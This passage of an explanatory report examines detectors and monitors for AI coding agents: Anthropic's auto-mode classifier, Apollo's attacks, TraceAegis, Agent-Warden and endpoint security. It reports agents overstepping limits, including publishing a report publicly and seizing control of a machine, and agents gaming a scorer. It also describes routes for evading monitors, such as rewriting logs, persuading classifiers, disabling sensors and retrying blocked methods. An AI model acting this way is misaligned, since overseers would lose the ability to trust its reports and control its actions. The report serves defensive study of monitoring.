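Anthropic tested the classifier on its employees' work and on invented attacks. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds a comparison with human reviewers and a test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. A stress test reported in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* had much worse results.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
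|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees | Not measured | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% | Not measured |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders | 5.7% | Not measured |
| 1,053 dangerous commands also shown to people | 11% | Not measured |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not measured |
| 253 actions in the stress test | 81.0% | 19.8% |

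The 0.4 per cent is a rate per tool call. If errors were independent, a harmless session with 28.5 calls, the average in ADR-Bench, would have about an 11 per cent chance of at least one wrongful block. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, reports a block in about 10 per cent of its sessions, though some of those blocks were presumably correct.

A wrongful block is less disruptive here than a false alarm in a security operations center, because the agent can usually find another way to continue or ask the user for permission. Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session.

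The 17 per cent is uncertain because it represents about nine misses out of 52 actions. Anthropic found these actions in sessions where an employee had refused permission or somebody had flagged the action afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing from the sample, and the classifier may be more likely to miss those too.

The stress test used 128 scenarios that differed in, among other things, how risky the environment was and how much an action could affect. Claude Opus judged the agent's actions, and people checked its judgements. Part of the high miss rate comes from actions that auto mode never sends to the classifier, such as edits inside the project folder. But among the 160 actions of the kind that auto mode does send, the classifier still missed 70.3 per cent of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the harmless ones. The difference in results suggests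 that the classifier's accuracy depends heavily on how clearly the user's request specifies what is allowed.

Apollo's test is better evidence than most of how well the classifier detects new attacks. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then improved the classifier. On a second set that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those that the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

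The classifier also did better than people. Paid testers did a coding task in which one permission prompt showed a dangerous command. They refused it only 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than they would be on their own projects. Even so, the result is evidence against relying on users to approve each action, especially since the refusal rate fell to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

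Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. This is only weak evidence that the classifier works, because just 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded on average against Claude models without it.

The same test is more informative about OpenAI's Codex, which has a similar feature called Auto-review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70 per cent. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the version tested is already out of date.

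### The request and the agent's explanation

Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the results of the calls. Anthropic chose this combination after trying others, so its account is the most direct evidence on whether prompts help.

Given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. Adding the user's messages reduced those false alarms. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results as well made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. Anthropic publishes no figures for these comparisons, so the size of each effect is unknown.

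The first result fits the earlier contractor example, where a detector can tell an authorised key upload from an injected one only by reading the request. The request mainly helps a detector recognise legitimate actions.

A vague request can also mislead a detector. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly decided that the user had consented to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes). The classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, which the user had never mentioned. Anthropic tried to fix such errors by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix did more harm than good.

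Anthropic leaves out the agent's messages mainly because they could persuade the classifier to allow something dangerous. An agent might write that the user had already approved an action, or that a file it wanted to delete was its own. Anthropic adds that a shorter record is easier to read, so persuasion may not be the only reason performance dropped.

A more basic problem is that nothing guarantees a language model's explanation describes what led to its action. If hidden instructions convince an agent that the developer wants `deploy.key` sent to a contractor, the agent might sincerely explain that it is completing the handover. A misaligned agent could also leave out its real reason. In either case, a detector that trusted the explanation would be less likely to raise an alarm.

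An agent's stated reasoning can still be useful when it is incriminating. OpenAI's agents discussed their attempts to deceive the automated scorer, and a detector that read those discussions would have had strong evidence against them. An innocent explanation is much weaker evidence, because working, hijacked and misaligned agents can all write one.

Anthropic therefore regards the two kinds of monitoring as complementary. A check on actions can catch an agent that conceals its reasoning, if the action itself breaks a rule. A monitor that reads reasoning can catch an agent whose plans look harmful even though its actions look harmless. ADR uses both kinds of evidence, but Li and colleagues never tested it without the reasoning, so it is unclear whether the reasoning helps or hurts detection.

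### Detectors that do without prompts

Companies often cannot obtain an agent's prompts or reasoning, because its maker or its users keep them confidential. *TraceAegis* describes a detector for this situation that uses only the agent's tool calls, their results and their order, which a company can record at a network gateway.

The detector first learns from normal sessions. It sorts the tools into levels by the order in which the agent calls them, and splits each session into short chains that follow those levels. A language model then summarises the conditions that normally lead to each chain. In a system that directs patients to hospital departments, for example, a complaint of knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. The detector flags a new session if it contains an unfamiliar chain, or if a familiar chain appears under the wrong conditions.

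The researchers tested it on two simulated agents, one for a clinic and one for company purchasing. The results below are for the best of five language models. The false-alarm figures are inferred from the reported precision, recall and accuracy, which imply about 300 harmless sessions in each test.

| Agent | Abnormal sessions caught, of 300 | Harmless sessions flagged, of about 300 |
|---|---|---|
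| Clinic | 289 | 10 |
| Purchasing | 280 | 21 |

These are false-positive rates of about 3 and 7 per cent, too high for a detector that has to find rare attacks among thousands of sessions. But the learned structure clearly helped. The reported scores for the clinic imply that removing the division into levels raised the number of false alarms from 10 to about 146.

In the purchasing test, the detector caught every session with an unfamiliar sequence of calls, but it missed 20 of the 150 in which the sequence was normal and the content was wrong. At the technology company mentioned earlier, it caught 132 of 140 staged changes to an agent's normal sequence. *TraceAegis* does not report how many false alarms the detector raised in that exercise.

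Both simulated agents followed fixed procedures, as did the one at the company, so these figures probably overstate how well the method would work for a coding agent on a developer's laptop. The figures suggest that a detector can work without reading the request when the agent does only one kind of job, because the request then adds little information.

### When the agent's logs are incomplete

An agent's logs are of limited use if they leave out what happened. An agent may write a script and run it with a single tool call, and the script can then start other programs and change files without further calls. A hook that runs before each tool call would run only once, before the script started. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by recording events in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

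Agent-Warden marks the agent's process and then passes the mark on in four situations:

- when a marked program starts another program;
- when a marked program writes to a file;
- when a program reads a marked file;
- when a marked program ends, in which case the program that started it receives the mark.

For each event that leads from *u* to *v*, where each is a program or a file, the rule is

mark(*v*) = mark(*v*) or mark(*u*).

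Later events therefore never remove a mark. A mark can also pass through a file to a program that the agent did not start, a link that a process tree would not contain.

In the main test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine later read it. Langfuse, a tool that records what an agent application reports about itself, did not record the last step. Each of Agent-Warden's two versions reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs, on both computers. Agent-Warden slowed the test workloads by 0.2 to 3.5 per cent.

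These numbers measure how complete the record is, not how well the system detects attacks. Agent-Warden does not read prompts or judge whether anything is malicious, so it has no recall or false-positive rate. The researchers used one prepared scenario and knew which chain to expect. They acknowledge that the fourth rule can connect programs that never exchanged data. If an agent edits many files, marks could spread to many ordinary programs. The current version doesn't follow network connections, so it could show that an agent had read a key but not that the key had left the machine.

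Records of a single session can also miss the origin of an attack. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, point out that malicious content can enter an agent's long-term memory in one session without causing immediate harm, then influence its decisions in a later one. A detector that examined only the later session would have the request and the harmful action, but not the malicious content that led from one to the other. It might still detect that the action did not fit the request.

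### Hijacking and misalignment

Most of these tests concern hijacking or other interference from outside. AgentDojo, the commissioned injection test and the staged attacks at Uber suggest that detectors that can read an agent's records can catch or stop many injections. The attacks came from fixed collections or from exercises, so the results don't show how well the detectors would work against an attacker who could study them and keep trying.

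Anthropic's tests cover one form of misalignment, which it calls overeager behaviour. The agent is trying to help but does something the user would not have approved. In one case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked it. All 52 real actions in the earlier table are of this type.

Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the sessions in which the user approved actions by hand, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Auto mode may be the reason for the lower rate, but users chose the mode themselves, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

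A misaligned agent might also pursue a goal of its own and try to hide it. Anthropic says it does not currently see this in practice, though it checks for it in every model it releases. The tests of ADR, auto mode and TraceAegis did not include such an agent. It would be harder to detect than an overeager agent, because it could choose actions that seemed to fit the user's request and give a plausible reason for each.

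## What should agent monitoring borrow, and what should it avoid?

An agent could also escape detection by interfering with the monitor. Endpoint security vendors already design for this, because malware and intruders may try to switch off their products. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 exposed a serious drawback of their solution.

### A sensor the agent cannot alter

Uber's sensor reads the session files that an agent writes about itself. These are the easiest records to collect, but they are also easy to falsify. Hernández and Lo Prete found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex keep session data and login tokens in predictable folders in the user's home directory, where any program running as that user can access them. The agent itself runs as that user, so it could in principle rewrite its own history before a sensor collects it.

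A hook is harder to avoid but covers less. Microsoft protects the setting that turns on Defender's hook-based checks so that an unauthorised program can't switch them off. But Defender inspects the agent only at fixed points in its loop, rather than monitoring the process continuously.

Hernández and Lo Prete argue for collecting events in the kernel, where the agent cannot influence the record. Security vendors have long done this on Windows. According to Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools*, kernel code can observe the whole system, load before most other software and handle heavy network traffic efficiently. It is also hard to disable, even for an attacker with administrator rights.

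Agent-Warden, a kernel-based tracker built by Cui and colleagues, offers this protection only on the assumption that neither an attacker nor a compromised agent has gained kernel-level privileges. That assumption is reasonable for a coding agent on a laptop, but OpenAI's agents gained full control of one of the machines they ran on.

If an agent disables a sensor, the records stop, and somebody has to notice. In November 2026 Microsoft announced a dashboard that shows which machines have an outdated copy of Defender or have lost contact with its servers. A laptop that stops reporting is weak evidence of tampering, because this also happens when someone closes it. A server that stops reporting while an agent is working on it should be checked sooner.

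### The outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its Windows sensors a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million machines, according to a Verge report quoted in OSNews' *Microsoft is moving antivirus providers out of the Windows kernel*. The update contained detection rules, not new program code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes them as "behavioral heuristics".

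The mistake dated from February, when CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule for attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The definition gave each rule 21 fields to compare with an event, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. The tests and the first few updates didn't expose the mismatch because they used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the sensor never looked up the missing value.

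One of the rules in the July update required a specific value in field 21. CrowdStrike's validation program approved the rule because the program was written for a sensor that supplied 21 values, but the actual sensor supplied fewer. The next time Windows notified the sensor of relevant activity, the sensor tried to read a value beyond the end of its list. An ordinary application with this fault could have closed and restarted, but the sensor was running in the kernel. Microsoft explains that kernel code can't restart that way, so Windows crashed.

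CrowdStrike tested the new type of rule with 12 automated cases and a stress test, but did not release the July rules in stages. If it had first sent them to 1 per cent of the affected machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A staged release leaves the other 99 per cent without the new detection for longer, which matters if attackers are already using the technique.

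### What vendors have changed since

CrowdStrike now checks that the number of fields matches, tests each field with specific values, and releases rules to progressively larger groups of machines. It also lets customers choose when and where to install the rules.

Microsoft placed similar demands on other vendors. Four months after the outage, Microsoft said it would require security products to roll out updates gradually, Geller writes in Cybersecurity Dive. By June 2025, according to SecurityWeek, vendors in Microsoft's antivirus partner programme also had to monitor those rollouts and test their incident response plans. CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services Outside Windows* lists another change, a feature called quick machine recovery.

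The larger change lets security products work outside the kernel. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) announced on 17 November 2026 that the Windows endpoint security platform was generally available on Windows 11. Windows collects the events and passes them to the security product, which runs in user mode, as ordinary applications do. The product can still request that Windows block an action. If a product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup, Windows has mechanisms to restore the system.

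Adoption has barely begun. Of the eight products on Microsoft's list, only those from Bitdefender and Sophos were due by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike's was due in early 2027. CrowdStrike says the platform will "augment" its kernel-level protection, which suggests that the company will keep its kernel driver. The first release covers areas such as files, processes and the Windows registry, but Microsoft does not list network connections, which matter when an agent may be sending a key to an outsider.

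Linux offers a compromise called eBPF, which lets small programs run inside the kernel under restrictions. Agent-Warden and the sensor that Hernández and Lo Prete used both run this way. Before loading an eBPF program, Linux tries to verify that it will read only valid memory and will not run forever, and rejects the program if it can't. CrowdStrike's fault was an invalid memory read, the kind of error this check is meant to stop. Cui and colleagues caution that eBPF's safeguards are not an absolute security boundary.

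An update can also make a detector worse without crashing anything. If a detector uses a language model, a new version of the model may classify the same session differently. In Uber's system, Li and colleagues keep the model version and instructions fixed, and rerun two benchmarks before changing either.

### Records that connect an action to its cause

An investigator may need to know which request led to an action, but a process tree does not contain that information. Uber's system links requests to actions using the agents' own session files.

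Li and colleagues rejected the simpler design of intercepting an agent's traffic. That design could provide this link only if agent programs attached the original request and the agent's reasoning to each tool call, perhaps in a new field for context and intent. The agent program would fill in that field, so a manipulated agent might supply a misleading reason. The field would be useful for reconstructing events, but a detector should not treat it as proof of what the user wanted.

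Agent-Warden takes its links from the kernel, which makes them harder to falsify, but it records nothing about the request. It also ignores failed file operations to avoid linking things that never affected each other, which means it misses some warning signs. An agent's blocked attempt to open a forbidden file, for example, may be the first evidence that something is wrong.

A company can combine the two kinds of record, as AgentSight does. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) sets out a similar principle for Windows, that agents should produce logs of their activities and Windows should be able to verify them with an audit log that reveals tampering.

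### A separate account for each agent

Telemetry normally records a coding agent's actions as its user's. Red Canary, a security company, calls the ability to distinguish agents from people and from other software "foundational to detection and response". That ability would have saved Huntress's analysts much of the work of separating Codex's commands from the intruders'.

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced separate standard accounts, without administrator rights, for agents that act on a user's behalf. Each agent works in its own Windows session with its own desktop, and has limited access to the user's files. When an agent needs files, Windows can give it access to six common folders, including Documents, Downloads and Desktop. A hijacked agent with that access could still steal the developer's `deploy.key` if it were in Documents, but normally couldn't access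 it if it were stored elsewhere in the developer's home directory.

In December 2025 these accounts were an experimental feature, switched off by default and intended for agents such as Microsoft's Copilot Actions. A coding agent that a developer starts from an ordinary command line would still use the developer's account. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) reports that a Microsoft feature for isolating agents and enforcing limits on their access became generally available on Windows 11 in October 2026.

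Companies also need to identify agents that use cloud services. Microsoft's Entra, a directory of the people and programs allowed to use a company's systems, now has a special type of identity for agents. Microsoft's *What are agent identities* gives reasons for this, including telling an agent's operations from a person's and giving each agent only the access it needs.

Giving agents their own identities does not automatically make their actions distinguishable in logs. Microsoft says Entra's audit logs do not distinguish agents by default. The logs label an agent identity's actions the same way as an ordinary application's. Some agents also have a user account, and actions from that account appear as a user's. An analyst has to look up the account's identifier to learn that it belongs to an agent, and may never do so without already suspecting one.

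The accounts also create new work and risks. When a company deletes an agent's identity, any user account attached to it can no longer log in, but it remains until someone removes it by hand. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) explains that Entra creates agent identities from a template called a blueprint, which holds the credentials for all of them. An attacker who steals those credentials may be able to act as every agent based on that blueprint.

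Giving agents their own accounts would not distinguish a hijacked agent from a working one, because both would use the same account. On the Mac that Elastic investigated, a separate account could have shown that Claude Code's shells opened the tunnel, but not who wanted it opened. The stronger argument for separate accounts is that they let a company restrict an agent without restricting its user, which limits the damage from a hijacking even if nobody detects it.

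### A shared catalogue of techniques

MITRE's ATLAS, a companion to ATT&CK, covers attacks that involve AI systems. Hernández and Lo Prete report that it had 16 tactics, more than 80 techniques and 52 case studies in March 2026.

ATLAS lists several attack techniques that an analyst used to ordinary intrusions might overlook. For example, an attacker can plant false information in an agent's long-term memory, or change the agent's configuration so that harmful instructions return in every session. One case study describes SesameOp, malware that communicated with its operators through OpenAI's API. A connection to OpenAI looks normal on a machine where people use agents, so a detector has to check which program made it.

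Hernández and Lo Prete labelled their four rules with both catalogues, ATLAS and ATT&CK, which is sensible because one incident can need both. In one ATLAS case, a malicious tool server used prompt injection to make the coding tool Cursor run a command that stole credentials. ATLAS has a name for the injection, and ATT&CK has long had names for running commands and stealing credentials.

Researchers can also use a catalogue to find what a test leaves out. Li and colleagues listed 17 techniques for attacking agents and found that none of the eight earlier benchmarks they examined covered more than six. But they compiled their own list, with ATLAS as only one source, because they thought threats to agents did not fit traditional checklists. Until researchers use the same list, a claim to cover "all techniques" means only those on the list the researchers chose.

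Neither catalogue records how often a technique occurs in harmless work. ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) also concentrates on attackers. A misaligned agent has no attacker behind it, but many of its actions, such as scanning a network, would still fit an ATT&CK technique.

### Rules about dangerous acts

Sophos's advice to keep alerting on risky actions, whoever takes them, is one of the better ideas to borrow. The detector does not have to distinguish working agents from hijacked or misaligned ones, and trusted agents are not exempt.

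Hernández and Lo Prete apply the same idea to the folders that hold agents' login tokens. Their rule alerts when any program outside the agent's process tree reads or changes files in those folders, whatever tool it uses. Few programs have a reason to do this, except perhaps backup software, so the rule should raise relatively few false alarms.

The drawback is that harmless actions will keep triggering alerts when agents do have a reason for them. A company can reduce these alerts by deciding in advance what its agents may do, which Sophos considers the broader question for its customers. If the company has told staff not to let agents import browser logins, an alert about a harmless import still identifies a violation that somebody can act on. Without a policy, an analyst has to judge each time whether the import was acceptable.

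### Recording, blocking and isolating

Endpoint products can respond to a suspicious action in several ways, and the stronger responses do more harm when the alarm is false.

| Response | Example | What a harmful agent can still do | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the action | Sophos's silent rules | Everything | Almost none |
| Raise an alert and let the action continue | Defender's audit mode | Everything, until an analyst steps in | An analyst's time |
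| Block the action | Defender's block mode | Try another method | An interrupted task |
| Kill the program responsible | Argus | Start another program | An interrupted task and perhaps lost work |
| Isolate the machine | Quarantine by an analyst | Continue with programs already running there | Everyone using the machine loses access to the network |

Isolation is effective against most coding agents because they depend on a model that runs elsewhere. Cutting the network connection also stops the agent from choosing its next step.

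A simple calculation shows when a strong response is worthwhile. Let *p* be the precision of the alerts, *L* the loss that the response prevents when an alert is true, and *C* the cost of the disruption when it is false. The response pays for itself on average if

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *L*/*C* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

In the earlier example where one session in 10,000 was hijacked, precision was about 0.9 per cent. An automatic response would then be worthwhile only if the loss it prevented was more than about 110 times the loss caused by a false alarm. Blocking the upload of a private key could easily pass that test, since a false alarm would take a minute or two of a developer's time, but isolating a busy server might not. In the example based on OpenAI's test, where 3 per cent of agents misbehaved, precision was about 74 per cent, so the loss prevented would need to be only a little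 over a third of the loss caused by a false alarm.

Important servers are difficult because both *L* and *C* are high. Microsoft is previewing a feature that lets companies restrict Defender's high-impact responses on their most critical systems, such as those that control access to other systems. This prevents a false alarm from shutting down the company, but it also weakens the response on the machines an intruder would most like to control.

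Blocking has a further problem with agents, which is that they try again. When Sophos's product blocked one download tool, Codex switched to another. Suppose that each new method has an independent 80 per cent chance of being blocked. An agent that tries up to five methods then has a

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent

chance of getting one through. But the first attempt alone has an 80 per cent chance of setting off an alert. If the product paused the agent after its first block, the chance of success would fall to 20 per cent. A pause after three blocks, the limit Claude Code uses for consecutive blocks, would leave it at about 49 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, because a rule that blocks one method may also cover the next.

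An early pause can stop legitimate work, as it would have with Codex's download. When Claude Code blocks an action, it explains why and asks for a safer approach. This should help an agent that is trying to do its job, but a hijacked agent might also learn from the explanation what to avoid.

### Trying a rule on harmless work first

A company should test a rule on agents' ordinary work before using it to block them. The PowerShell rule that Sophos had to adjust was more than five years old, so nobody could have tested it on coding agents when it was written. A good record with people and scripts is therefore little evidence that a rule will work well on agents.

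Audit modes and silent rules make such a trial possible. Staged releases can help too. CrowdStrike monitors each group of machines for crashes and a sudden rise in false alarms before sending a rule to the next group.

Real attacks also go ahead during the trial, so its length matters. The earlier example required about 33,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm to show that a detector was accurate enough for even odds. Uber's agents run more than 10,000 sessions a day and would reach that number in less than four days. A company with 100 sessions a day would need about eleven months. It could reasonably block some actions sooner, if its agents never need them and they would do great damage, and keep the rest in audit mode.

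A vendor's test score cannot replace the trial. Every alert that Uber's system raised on its own benchmark was correct, but in daily use, analysts judged only about a third of its alerts to be true.

Attacks made up 13.9 per cent of the tasks in the benchmark, which Li and colleagues say they did not design to match how often attacks occur at Uber. They add that many of the false alerts in real use were deliberately cautious referrals of complicated sessions, which analysts then cleared. The benchmark can still help a buyer compare detectors tested on the same tasks, but a company that used the score to decide how many analysts to hire would have hired too few.

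### Limits on collecting prompts

Prompts can explain an agent's actions, but they can also contain passwords, customer records and employees' private remarks. A central store of them would be valuable to a thief. Uber lets only security staff read the prompts it stores, removes secrets from them where it can and deletes them after 13 months.

Some kinds of monitoring need less prompt data. Agent-Warden collects no prompts, though it can't determine whether an action fits the request. Uber's credential check examines each prompt on its way to the agent and can block it before it leaves the machine. This kind of check doesn't need to keep copies of harmless prompts.

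Removing secrets from stored prompts can also make a leak harder to investigate, because an investigator may need the exact string to find out which key to replace.

Deleting records quickly protects employees but can erase the start of an incident. OpenAI's agents began using their message board about two weeks before staff noticed it in late May 2026. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the test came on 19 July, and if OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, the earliest messages would have been gone by then. Defender's six-month retention would have kept them.
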